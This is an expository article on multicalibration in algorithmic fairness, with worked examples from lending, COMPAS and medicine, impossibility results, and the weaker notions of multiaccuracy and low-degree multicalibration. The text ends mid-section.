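# Multicalibration and its Fourier analysis

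## Calibrated predictions that fail some groups

Multicalibration is a requirement on algorithms that use past cases to predict probabilities, such as the chance that a loan applicant will repay or that a patient will need a hospital bed. The predictions must match observed frequencies in the population as a whole and also within each of a large family of overlapping groups, such as women, people under thirty, and women under thirty. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) as a protection against discrimination. It has since found uses well outside fairness, and *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists pseudorandomness and computational complexity among them. Fourier analysis applies because a group defined by yes-or-no attributes is a function of those attributes, and any such function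 is a weighted sum of simple patterns of pluses and minuses. The weights help show which errors can be detected by checking a given family of groups.

### What a calibrated prediction is

The lender has a file on each applicant x that lists income, debts and past loans. The outcome y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise. A *predictor* p is a function that gives each x a probability p(x) that y equals 1.

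No matter how detailed a person's file is, some uncertainty about the outcome remains, so we compare predictions with the *true probability* p\*(x), the chance that y = 1 given everything recorded about x. The *residual* is the true probability minus the prediction, p\*(x) − p(x), and it is positive when the prediction is too low for that person. The lender can't observe p\*(x), only who repaid, so it averages y − p(x) over many people. On a large set of people, this average nearly equals the average residual.

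A *level set* is the set of all individuals who receive the same prediction v. A predictor is *calibrated* if, among those given prediction v, a fraction v have the outcome. Put another way, the average residual on every level set is zero. Here is a calibrated predictor for a thousand invented applicants:

| Prediction v | Applicants in the level set | Number who repaid | Share who repaid | Average residual |
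|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 540 | 0.9 | 0 |

A loan officer can rely on these predictions for applicants in general, but they may be wrong for a particular group. Suppose that 100 of the 300 people in the middle row belong to a minority, and that 80 of those 100 repaid. Then 100 of the other 200 repaid. The prediction of 0.6 is too low by 0.2 for the minority and too high by 0.1 for everyone else, and the errors cancel in the row total.

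Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, give a starker case. Of 100 released prisoners with a predicted risk of 0.8, 80 reoffend, so the score is calibrated. But 81 of the 100 are men, and all but one of the men reoffend. None of the other 19 people reoffends.

A milder failure occurs in practice with COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the news organisation ProPublica, reports that among defendants rated high risk in Broward County, Florida, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. A judge who reads the rating the same way for both sexes will overestimate the women's risk.

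### Two attributes, four cells

Checking calibration separately for men and women, and then for each racial group, is a natural repair but isn't enough, as a small example shows.

Suppose each person has two attributes, x1 and x2, each coded +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The true probability of the outcome is 0.5 + 0.3·x1·x2, and the predictor assigns 0.5 to everyone.

| x1 | x2 | Share of population | True probability | Prediction | Residual |
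|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| +1 | −1 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| −1 | +1 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| −1 | −1 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 |

The predictor has one level set, the whole population, and the true probability averages 0.5 over it, so the predictor is calibrated overall. Among people with x1 = +1, half have true probability 0.8 and half have 0.2, which again averages to 0.5. The same holds for the groups with x2 = +1, x1 = −1 and x2 = −1, so the predictor is also calibrated on every group defined by a single attribute.

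But the predictor is wrong about every person. Where both attributes are +1, for example, it predicts 0.5 and the true value is 0.8. The residual is 0.3·x1·x2, which averages to zero over x2 when x1 is fixed. Only a group defined using both attributes can reveal the error.

The four-cell example is modeled on one from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They imagine a population split evenly and independently by race and gender, and a classifier that accepts exactly the black men and the white women. It accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the black people and half of the white people, but no black women. They call this *fairness gerrymandering*. In their example the pattern is in the decisions, whereas in the four-cell example it is in the truth and the predictor is constant, but the pattern cancels out in the same way.

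Errors in real data seldom cancel as completely as in the four-cell example, where correcting for each attribute separately would achieve nothing. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) predicted which emergency patients at two Boston hospitals would need admission, and measured calibration error in groups that combine race or ethnicity with gender. At the first hospital, correcting the model for each attribute separately cut the average error in those groups from 0.083 to 0.074, and correcting for the combinations cut it to 0.065. At the second, a children's hospital, the same corrections cut it from 0.111 to 0.086 and 0.080. The single-attribute corrections therefore achieved half of the improvement from correcting for combinations at the first hospital and about four-fifths at the second.

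### Hiding harm in an average

The four-cell predictor assigns every member of the group x1 = +1 the group's average, which is the fraction of members who have the outcome. Doing this for any group makes a predictor perfectly calibrated on that group, but the predictions don't distinguish between members. The same holds for the whole population. As *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* points out, a predictor that always outputs the average label is perfectly calibrated.

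Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a community S whose members are, on average, unlikely to repay a mortgage. A learning algorithm tuned to the bank's returns may predict well mainly outside S, where there is more to gain, and assign everyone in S the same low probability of repayment. That probability is correct on average, but the bank then refuses the members of S who would have repaid, which further reduces the group's already small number of borrowers.

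A bank could also do this on purpose. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes how. Suppose that black and white applicants within a zip code default at similar rates, but that black applicants tend to live in zip codes with high default rates. A bank that bases its risk estimates on zip code alone will have calibrated scores but turn away creditworthy black applicants. This is close to redlining, the historical and illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood.

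An algorithm can also favour a group by ignoring information about its members. In an example from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend. The algorithm sorts black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, and labels every white defendant 20%. Both sets of labels are calibrated, but a court that detains anyone above 30% would jail some black defendants and no white ones. The paper reports no evidence that organisations have deliberately withheld information in this way. The same harm can occur unintentionally, because an algorithm with little data on a group may be unable to improve on predicting the group's average.

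### From a few groups to very many

Checking calibration on finer groups can reveal errors that coarse groups hide. But if each person is a group of one, calibration requires p(x) = p\*(x) for everyone, which no one can learn from a small sample.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who, once the outcomes are known, picks out a set of people who did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have missed potential it could have detected, or these people may just have been lucky. Kearns and colleagues similarly note that an auditor can accuse any imperfect classifier of unfairness to the set of people it misclassified. Such a complaint is overfitting, because the auditor chose the group to match the errors.

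In 2017, both teams independently proposed fixing a very large family of groups in advance, limited to groups that a reasonably simple rule can pick out. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require the rule to work from the individual's data and belong to a limited class of computations, such as all combinations of four attributes or all small decision trees. If a rule in the class identifies the qualified members of S, the predictor must be accurate about them. The groups may overlap in complicated ways and need not be defined by race or sex. In the four-cell example, combinations of two attributes would be enough.

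Kearns and colleagues start instead from legally or socially protected attributes and all the groups that one can build from them. They cite Facebook's rules on hate speech, which protected "black women" as a class distinct from black people and from women. With d protected attributes there are 2^d such combinations, so checking them one at a time soon becomes impractical. Both teams connected the search for a failing group to a known problem in machine learning.

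Each team saw its proposal, a guarantee for every group in a rich family, as a middle course between guarantees for a few large groups and guarantees for individuals. Guarantees for a few large groups are easy to check but weak. Guarantees for individuals, such as the demand that similar people receive similar treatment, are strong but need assumptions about who counts as similar, or about the form of the truth, that are hard to justify. The teams differed on what should hold inside each group. Kearns and colleagues asked for equal rates of positive decisions or of false positives, while Hébert-Johnson and colleagues asked for calibration.

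### Why calibration rather than equal error rates

The choice came during a public dispute about COMPAS. ProPublica found that among defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, replied that a given score meant much the same thing for both races. ProPublica's own figures largely support this. Among those with a medium or high score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

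A better tool could almost never satisfy both sides. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that scores can satisfy both calibration within each group and *balance* only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same base rate (the fraction of members with the outcome). Balance requires that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people who lack it. It generalises equal error rates from yes-or-no decisions to scores.

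The reason fits in a few lines. Let b be a group's base rate, s₁ the average prediction for its members with y = 1, and s₀ the average for its members with y = 0. Calibration makes the group's average prediction equal to b, so

b·s₁ + (1 − b)·s₀ = b, which rearranges to b·(1 − s₁ + s₀) = s₀.

Balance makes s₁ and s₀ the same for both groups. If the bracket is not zero, the equation determines b, so both groups have the same base rate. If the bracket is zero, then s₁ = 1 + s₀, which is possible only when s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, meaning prediction is perfect. In ProPublica's counts, about 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and COMPAS did not predict perfectly, so its scores could not be both calibrated and balanced.

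Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even approximate versions can hold only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect, and *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) finds that the conflict remains even if only a weighted sum of the error rates has to match across groups. The one real way around the theorem is to require calibration of the scores and equal error rates of the classifications that accompany them, as *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) demonstrates on COMPAS. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it applies both requirements to a single set of scores.

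Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use an example about rain to argue for calibration as a requirement on a predictor's scores. A year ahead, an algorithm forecasts the chance of rain on ten winter days in each of two cities, giving 0.8 for every day in city A and 0.2 for every day in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two of the days in B, so the forecasts are calibrated. But they violate balance, because the sunny days in A had a forecast of 0.8 and the sunny days in B had a forecast of 0.2. The mayor of A complains that her sunny days were just as sunny as B's but got a more pessimistic forecast. However, nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance.

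A forecast of 0.5 for every day in both cities would satisfy her, because it is balanced. It is also calibrated over the twenty days taken together, but it is 0.3 too low for A and 0.3 too high for B. Requiring balance can therefore move predictions away from the true probabilities, which pass every calibration check on every group because their residuals are zero everywhere. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a medical example. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and lowering their predicted risk to even out the false positives helps nobody.

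Defenders of equal error rates reply, with good reason, that requiring them gives lenders an incentive to improve their predictions. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed a rule called equal opportunity, under which people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. When a lender predicts badly for some group, its creditworthy members ordinarily bear the burden of the uncertainty. Under equal opportunity the lender bears it, and the lender can collect better data. Using 301,536 credit scores from 2003, they calculated that a single race-blind threshold would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, and equalising both kinds of error 80.2%. They added that a violation of their condition is a reason to look further and does not prove unfairness.

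Philosophers and lawyers have defended both sides. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration tells us what to believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how we act. She also thinks a lopsided ratio of false positives to false negatives is a reason to suspect injustice. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues instead that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a procedure to be fair, and that calibration is necessary once the decision thresholds are appropriate. Loi and Heitz think the answer depends on the case, because what matters is whether the scores leave one group worse off.

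Their test is not trivial, because miscalibration does not always hurt the affected group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examines a financial technology firm whose risk model was miscalibrated by race and gender. Adding both attributes to the model fixed the calibration, but it would also have cut approvals of black borrowers by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Fair lending law forbids such a model in any case.

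The rain example shows that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness, but it involves data that are measured the same way in every city. Hellman observes that arrest records may not be so even, since they reflect where the police look as well as who commits crimes. Calibration does not correct this, because the true probability p\* is defined relative to the record, and a predictor that matches a biased record in every group reproduces its bias. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede this, and also that preferential treatment may be in order where past discrimination has shaped the data. One option they suggest is to obtain accurate predictions for every group first, and then apply a correction of the kind that Hardt and colleagues designed.

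## What multicalibration requires

The lender's prediction of 0.6 was right on average but too low for the minority applicants who received it. Multicalibration rules out such errors by requiring calibration at each predicted value within each group.

### The exact definition

Fix a family G of groups, and describe each group by its *indicator* g, the function that equals 1 on members and 0 on everyone else. A predictor p is *multicalibrated* with respect to G if, for every g in G and every value v that some members receive,

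E[y | p(x) = v, g(x) = 1] = v.

Noarov and Roth (2023) state the definition in this form in *The Scope of Multicalibration*. E stands for an average over the population, and the conditions after the bar restrict the average to members of the group whose prediction is v. These people form a *slice* of the group, and in every slice a fraction v must have the outcome. The 100 minority applicants with a prediction of 0.6 are a slice in which 80% repaid, so the lender's predictor fails this requirement.

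The same condition can be written as

E[g(x)·1{p(x) = v}·(y − v)] = 0,

where 1{p(x) = v} equals 1 for people who receive prediction v and 0 for everyone else. The left side adds up y − v over the slice and divides by the size of the whole population. For the minority applicants it is 0.2 × 100/1000 = 0.02. This form also works when g takes values between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a person belongs to a group.

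### Allowing for error

No one can meet the exact definition with a finite sample, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow a tolerance α. A predictor is *α-calibrated* on a group if we can set aside at most a fraction α of the members so that the average residual in every remaining slice lies between −α and α. It is *α-multicalibrated* if this holds for every group in the family.

The tolerance applies to the average error within a slice, so smaller slices are allowed less total error. If each slice were instead allowed a total error proportional to the whole population, an inaccurate predictor could pass the test by giving nearly everyone a slightly different value, because each slice would contain too few people to exceed the limit.

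To be workable, the definition also needs a minimum size γ, the smallest share of the population that a group in the family may have. Measuring the average over a group with share γ to within α means measuring population-wide averages to within αγ, which is 0.001 when α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01.

The other parameter, λ, deals with predictors that rarely give two people exactly the same value. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width λ, treat predictions in the same interval as one value, and check only slices that contain at least a fraction αλ of the group. For example, take α = λ = 0.1 and a group of 10,000 people. There are ten intervals, and slices of fewer than 100 people go unchecked. Together these slices contain fewer than 1,000 people, within the 10% that the definition sets aside. If the larger slices pass, replacing each prediction with the average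 prediction in its interval gives a predictor that is (α + λ)-multicalibrated, which is a tolerance of 0.2 in this example.

More recent work usually measures the error with a single number. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) and Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, both use a sum over predicted values:

MC(p) = max over g in G of Σ_v |E[g(x)·1{p(x) = v}·(y − v)]|.

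For an ordinary group, each term is the slice's share of the population times the size of its average residual. The absolute value stops an underestimate at one prediction from cancelling an overestimate at another. Adding up the terms gives the error of one group, and MC(p), the *multicalibration error*, is the error of the worst group. (Both papers write v − y where this formula has y − v, which makes no difference inside an absolute value.)

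Because the sum weights each slice by its size, a tiny group can have very bad predictions and hardly affect the total. Suppose a predictor gives everyone 0.5, so that each group has a single slice:

| Group | Share of population | Average true probability | Average residual | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.52 | +0.02 | 0.008 |
| B | 1% | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.1% | 0.90 | +0.40 | 0.0004 |

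If these three groups are the whole family, the multicalibration error is 0.008. It comes from group A, whose predictions are nearly correct on average. Under the 2017 definition with α = 0.1, group A passes and groups B and C fail, unless the minimum size excludes them from the family.

Each measure bounds the other. If a predictor is α-calibrated on a group with share μ of the population, its summed error on that group is at most 2αμ. The members who were kept contribute at most αμ. Those set aside make up at most a fraction α of the group and have residuals no larger than 1, so they also contribute at most αμ. Conversely, a summed error of ε means an average error of ε/μ within the group. Slices with an error above √(ε/μ) can hold at most a fraction √(ε/μ) of the group, so the predictor is α-calibrated on it with α = √(ε/μ). For ε = 0.01, this gives α = 0.2 when the group is a quarter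 of the population. When the group is 1% of the population, it gives α = 1, which is no guarantee.

Other versions also give weaker guarantees for smaller groups. Noarov and Roth let the average squared error within a group be as large as α divided by the group's share of the population. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) gives a version that bounds |E[g(x)·(y − v) | p(x) = v]| for each v separately. This bound accounts for the size of the level set but not for the size of the group inside it.

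Some papers, including Okoroafor's, replace g with a function h that equals +1 on members and −1 on everyone else. Since h = 2g − 1, the error measured with h is at most the whole population's error plus twice the group's error. The two conventions therefore agree up to a factor of 3, provided the family includes the whole population. The ±1 form suits Fourier analysis, whose basic patterns take the same two values.

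### A different group at each prediction

In the formula for MC(p), a single group has to account for the errors at every prediction. If one group gets bad predictions at 0.3 and another at 0.7, their errors don't add up. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, moved the maximum inside the sum:

SMC(p) = Σ_v max over g in G of |E[g(x)·1{p(x) = v}·(y − v)]|.

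This is the *swap multicalibration error*. It is never smaller than MC(p), and when either is zero, so is the other.

When multicalibration is only approximate, the swap error can be much larger than the multicalibration error. Okoroafor gives an example, restated here with ordinary groups and ten predicted values. There are twenty equally common types of people, two at each value. At each value, the predictor is 0.25 too high for one type and 0.25 too low for the other, so it is calibrated overall. The family has ten groups, each made up of one underestimated type. Each group is a twentieth of the population, so the multicalibration error is 0.25/20 = 0.0125. But every level set contains one of these groups, so the swap error is ten times as large, 0.125. With more predicted values, the multicalibration error shrinks towards zero, but the swap error stays at 0.125 and the predictor is still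 off by 0.25 for everyone.

Dwork, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, independently defined a closely related notion called *strict multicalibration*. In their example, each prediction has its own group, made up of exactly the people who receive that prediction and have the outcome. The ordinary error still goes to zero as the number of predictions grows.

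A small swap error is more useful than a small ordinary error to someone who has to act on a particular prediction. A prediction counts as bad here if some group's error at that prediction, weighted by the group's share of the level set, is at least 0.1. Gopalan and colleagues show that with a swap error of 0.01, at most 10% of people receive a bad prediction. An ordinary error of 0.01 gives the same bound for each group taken alone, but different predictions can be bad for different groups, so everyone could receive a prediction that is bad for some group.

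Rounding removes much of the difference. Okoroafor proves that moving every prediction to the midpoint of one of K equal intervals gives a swap error of at most K·MC(p) + 1/(2K), because each interval contributes at most the old multicalibration error and no prediction moves by more than 1/(2K). With an original error of 0.0001 and 100 intervals, the bound is 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015. Gopalan and colleagues proved a similar result earlier and showed that the standard 2017 algorithm already achieves a small swap error. They regard the two notions as essentially equivalent. That is reasonable when building a predictor, but the twenty-type example shows that the choice of measure matters a great deal when judging a finished predictor that cannot be rounded.

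### What overlap adds

Groups that don't overlap can be recalibrated separately. When groups overlap, a person's single prediction has to suit every group the person belongs to, and this can determine predictions for groups outside the family.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a population S in which half the members, S′, have true probability 1 and the other half have true probability 0. Predicting 0.5 for everyone is calibrated on S. If S′ is added to the family, every prediction in S′ must be 1, because everyone in S′ has the outcome. The rest of S is not in the family, but the total residual at each value v is zero on both S and S′, so it is also zero on the rest of S. The predictor must therefore be calibrated there too, and since no one there has the outcome, its predictions must be 0.

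The same reasoning applies to any weighted sum of indicators. Let h(x) = w₁g₁(x) + w₂g₂(x). At each value v,

E[h(x)·1{p(x) = v}·(y − v)] = w₁·E[g₁(x)·1{p(x) = v}·(y − v)] + w₂·E[g₂(x)·1{p(x) = v}·(y − v)].

Taking absolute values and adding over v shows that the error on h is at most |w₁| times the error on g₁ plus |w₂| times the error on g₂. With more groups, the error on h is at most MC(p) times the sum of the absolute weights. For example, the indicator of the rest of S is the indicator of S minus that of S′, so the error there is at most 2·MC(p). *Omnipredictors* (2021) proves that multicalibration carries over to weighted sums in this way, and Gopalan and colleagues prove it for the swap version.

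This guarantee does not extend to intersections. The indicator of an intersection is the product g₁·g₂, which in general is not a weighted sum of g₁, g₂ and the whole population. In the four-cell example, the groups x1 = +1 and x2 = +1 both pass exactly, but their intersection is a quarter of the population and has a residual of +0.3, which gives a weighted error of 0.075. The union of the two groups has a total weighted residual of −0.075. These two totals must cancel because g₁ + g₂ equals the indicator of the union plus the indicator of the intersection, but neither has to be small.

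One could also require calibration on intersections of groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* points out that k groups divide the population into at most 2^k cells of people with identical memberships, and that predicting the average outcome in each cell is calibrated on every group. These predictions are also calibrated on every intersection. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) uses the same division when forecasts are made one at a time, provided the groups don't depend on the forecasts. But 30 groups can produce more than a billion cells, most of them with nobody in the sample. Multicalibration on the 30 groups requires much less, and it remains meaningful when most cells are empty.

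### From one group to every group

How strict multicalibration is depends almost entirely on the family of groups. If the whole population is the only group, the definition reduces to ordinary calibration, which a constant prediction can satisfy. If there are several disjoint groups, predicting one constant for each group is enough.

At the other extreme, every individual is a group. The exact definition then requires p(x) = p\*(x). Without a minimum group size, the approximate version from 2017 requires every prediction to be within α of p\*(x). In the summed approximate version, one person in a population of N contributes at most 1/N to the error, so every predictor has a multicalibration error close to zero when N is large.

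A small summed error guarantees accurate predictions only if the family contains large groups whose membership correlates with the predictor's errors. The family of all subsets includes the group of everyone whose prediction is too low and the group of everyone whose prediction is too high. The errors on these two groups add up to the average of |p\*(x) − p(x)|, so the multicalibration error is at least half of that average.

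It is more realistic to protect every group that a small circuit can recognise. A *circuit* is a fixed network of logic gates that reads a person's attributes as bits and outputs yes or no, and its size is the number of gates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that if each group can be recognised by a circuit of size s and makes up at least a share γ of the population, then some α-multicalibrated predictor has a circuit of size at most a constant times s/(α⁴γ). This bound does not depend on the number of groups or on how complicated p\* is.

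Such a predictor can still be far from p\*. If a coin toss set each person's true probability to 0 or 1, in a population far larger than the number of small circuits, then almost certainly about half the members of every large group that a small circuit recognises would have probability 1. Predicting 0.5 for everyone would nearly satisfy multicalibration, although it would be wrong by 0.5 about each person. The definition allows this deliberately. Describing a random subset takes about as many bits as there are people, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues think it unreasonable to hold a predictor responsible for such groups.

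Dwork and colleagues prove that no small predictor can pass the tests of all polynomial-size circuits, even if it only has to get the average right in each group. A guarantee for "every efficiently recognisable group" therefore needs a limit on circuit size, chosen in advance, and a predictor that is allowed to exceed that limit. In cryptography, by contrast, small programs can produce output that looks random to much more powerful tests.

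### Objections

Multicalibration does not correct bias in the recorded outcomes, such as the uneven arrest records that Hellman describes. Suppose 30% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but the police record two thirds of the offenders in one and one third in the other, so the recorded rates are 20% and 10%. Predictions of 0.2 and 0.1 then have zero residual, and no choice of groups will reveal that the true rates are equal. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say unfair data is the most important issue that multicalibration leaves out, and they claim only to prevent discrimination that arises while an algorithm learns from the data.

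Statistical methods can correct for wrong labels when someone knows how the labels went wrong. For example, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) shows how to estimate multicalibration error from two sets of people without individual labels and an estimate of the share of positives in each set. Its error bound includes a term for errors in those estimates. A similar correction for the two neighbourhoods would require the fraction of offenders that the police miss in each, which is disputed.

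Another difficulty is who chooses the groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) raises this objection to the subgroup fairness of Kearns and colleagues. A survey might offer 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, giving 2,520 combinations. The paper finds no clear principle for when to stop combining attributes, and no moral justification for considering only single attributes.

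Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid part of this problem by limiting the complexity of the rules that define groups, so nobody has to rank identities. This also helps where the law forbids singling people out by sensitive traits. However, someone still chooses the class of rules, the minimum group size and which attributes to record. If the only recorded attribute is membership in the community S, no rule can identify its creditworthy members, so multicalibration does not help them.

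p\* is guaranteed to pass every check only for groups that the file determines. Suppose the file omits sex, and equal numbers of women and men have identical files but true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. Then p\*(x) is 0.5 for all of them, and it is miscalibrated for both sexes. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) lets a group depend on a sensitive attribute that is not an input to the model. Its definition therefore covers this failure, but a model without access to the attribute may be unable to repair it.

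Many groups are also too small to check. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that most combinations of attributes are sparsely represented in the data. For 25 people with a true probability of 0.5, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a gap of 0.15 between the prediction and the observed frequency is weak evidence of miscalibration. Cutting the standard deviation to 0.01 takes 2,500 people in each slice.

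Adding up errors over many slices inflates the total error, because chance errors cannot cancel once their signs are removed. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) measured this in two artificial settings, peer review and credit risk, where the true probabilities are known. With ten bins of predictions and about fifty groups in each setting, even the true probabilities had a positive estimated multicalibration error at every sample size tested. An auditor who finds a nonzero error first has to ask how large an error a perfect predictor would have had on the same sample.

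The available remedies all reduce protection for small groups. The 2017 definition excludes them, and the summed error gives them little weight. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) objects to such weighting in subgroup fairness because a small minority is then unlikely ever to count as the worst-treated group, and the same objection applies to the summed multicalibration error. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes a more general dilemma, in which fairness measures become meaningless if they rely on estimates for tiny groups but may lower the standard of fairness if they avoid such estimates. More data on the small groups would help. Without it, a multicalibration certificate should state the smallest group size it covers, since people in smaller groups might otherwise assume that it protects them.

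Finally, correct probabilities can lead to harmful decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) studies models whose predictions of patient outcomes guide treatment. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients with low predicted survival whom it would have helped, those patients do worse than before, and the model appears to have ranked them correctly. The paper also proves that a model calibrated both before and after deployment does not improve treatment decisions. Outcomes have not changed in that case, so the doctors either made the same decisions as before or changed them only where treatment makes no difference.

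Multicalibration concerns outcomes under whatever policy produced the data. It does not establish how survival would change with treatment, which is a causal question that a doctor also needs answered. A hospital that uses a model to improve care should expect the model's predictions to become miscalibrated, and should not treat that alone as a fault.

### Statistics other than the mean

When the outcome is a number, such as days in hospital, a predictor might estimate its median or another quantile instead of its mean. Multicalibration then requires that, in every slice, the same statistic of the actual outcomes equals the predicted value. Noarov and Roth prove that, under mild conditions, this is possible exactly when the statistic is *elicitable*, meaning that predicting it minimizes the average of some loss function. The mean minimizes average squared error, and quantiles also have a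 suitable loss function.

The variance is not elicitable. Suppose the outcome is always 0 for half the population and always 1 for the other half. The variance is 0 for each person, so a perfect predictor outputs 0 for everyone. This puts everyone in a single slice, where the variance of the outcomes is 0.25. Predicting the mean and the variance together solves the problem, because the two halves then fall into different slices. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the summed error to such combinations.

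## Weaker requirements and what they miss

To check multicalibration, an auditor needs enough people at each predicted value in every group. Weaker requirements pool people with different predictions, which makes the requirements easier to enforce but lets errors at one prediction cancel errors at another.

### Multiaccuracy

A predictor is *multiaccurate* with respect to a family G if, for every g in G,

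E[g(x)·(y − p(x))] = 0.

The requirement is that the average prediction in each group equals the fraction of members who have the outcome. Its formula is the multicalibration formula without the factor 1{p(x) = v}. An approximate version lets the average in the formula differ from zero by up to τ for each group.

Ordinary regression produces multiaccurate predictors. Suppose p is a weighted sum of group indicators, and we choose the weights to minimize the average squared error E[(y − p(x))²]. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to the weight on each indicator g is zero. That derivative is −2·E[g(x)·(y − p(x))], so the multiaccuracy condition holds for g. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) extends this to generalized linear models, which include logistic regression. Multiaccuracy is much harder to enforce when the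 family is hard to search, as the family of all products of attributes appears to be.

An example from Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, shows how little multiaccuracy can guarantee. Half of a population has a true probability of 0.7 and the other half 0.3. A predictor that assigns 1 to the first half and 0 to the second has the right average, 0.5, so it is multiaccurate if the whole population is the only group. It is also badly overconfident, yet common error measures favor it over the truth. Among people without the outcome, its average prediction is 0.3, while the true probabilities average 0.42. Among people with the outcome, the averages are 0.7 and 0.58. (The paper gives 0.58 as the average for people without the outcome, which is a slip.)

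### Two intermediate requirements

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues introduced *calibrated multiaccuracy*, which requires multiaccuracy on every group and calibration on the whole population, but not calibration within each group.

*Low-degree multicalibration* keeps the groups but replaces the level-set indicators with powers of the prediction. A predictor satisfies it at degree k if, for every g in G and every j from 0 to k − 1,

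E[g(x)·p(x)^j·(y − p(x))] = 0.

Degree-one multicalibration is multiaccuracy. Degree-two multicalibration also requires E[g(x)·p(x)·(y − p(x))] = 0, which rules out residuals that rise or fall steadily with the prediction.

The three invented predictors below show how these requirements differ. The family consists of the whole population and a group A that makes up half of it. All the listed types of people are equally common, and for P and Q the types are spread evenly between A and everyone else.

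| Predictor | Predictions | True probabilities | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 1 | 0.3, 0.7 | Multiaccuracy | Degree two, calibration |
| Q | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.8 | Degree two | Degree three, calibration |
| R | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.6 in A; 0.2, 0.8 outside A | Calibrated multiaccuracy | Degree two, multicalibration |

P is the overconfident predictor. Q predicts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with residuals of +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1, which add up to zero. Multiplying each residual by its prediction also gives a sum of zero, since 0.03 − 0.10 + 0.07 = 0. But Q is not calibrated, because people who receive a prediction of 0.5 have a true probability of 0.3.

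R is calibrated on the whole population because, at each predicted value, the errors inside and outside A cancel. It is multiaccurate on A because the residuals there, +0.1 and −0.1, average to zero. But members of A who receive a prediction of 0.3 have a true probability of 0.4, so R is not multicalibrated on A.

Multiaccuracy is therefore the weakest of these requirements and multicalibration the strongest. Calibrated multiaccuracy and degree two lie between them, and Q and R show that neither implies the other. No degree guarantees calibration for all predictors. Degree k places k conditions on each group, and if a predictor takes k + 1 values, some nonzero pattern of residuals satisfies all of them. If it takes only k values, the average residual in every slice must be zero, so the predictor is multicalibrated.

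### When correct averages are useless

A bank or hospital usually wants to predict outcomes for individuals. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) ask how well a multiaccurate predictor does this compared with the functions in its family. Each function c outputs a number from −1 to +1, where +1 is a guess that the outcome will occur and −1 is a guess that it won't. Its *correlation* with the outcomes is E[c(x)·(2y − 1)], which is 1 if every guess is right, 1/2 if 75% of the guesses are right, and 0 for coin tosses.

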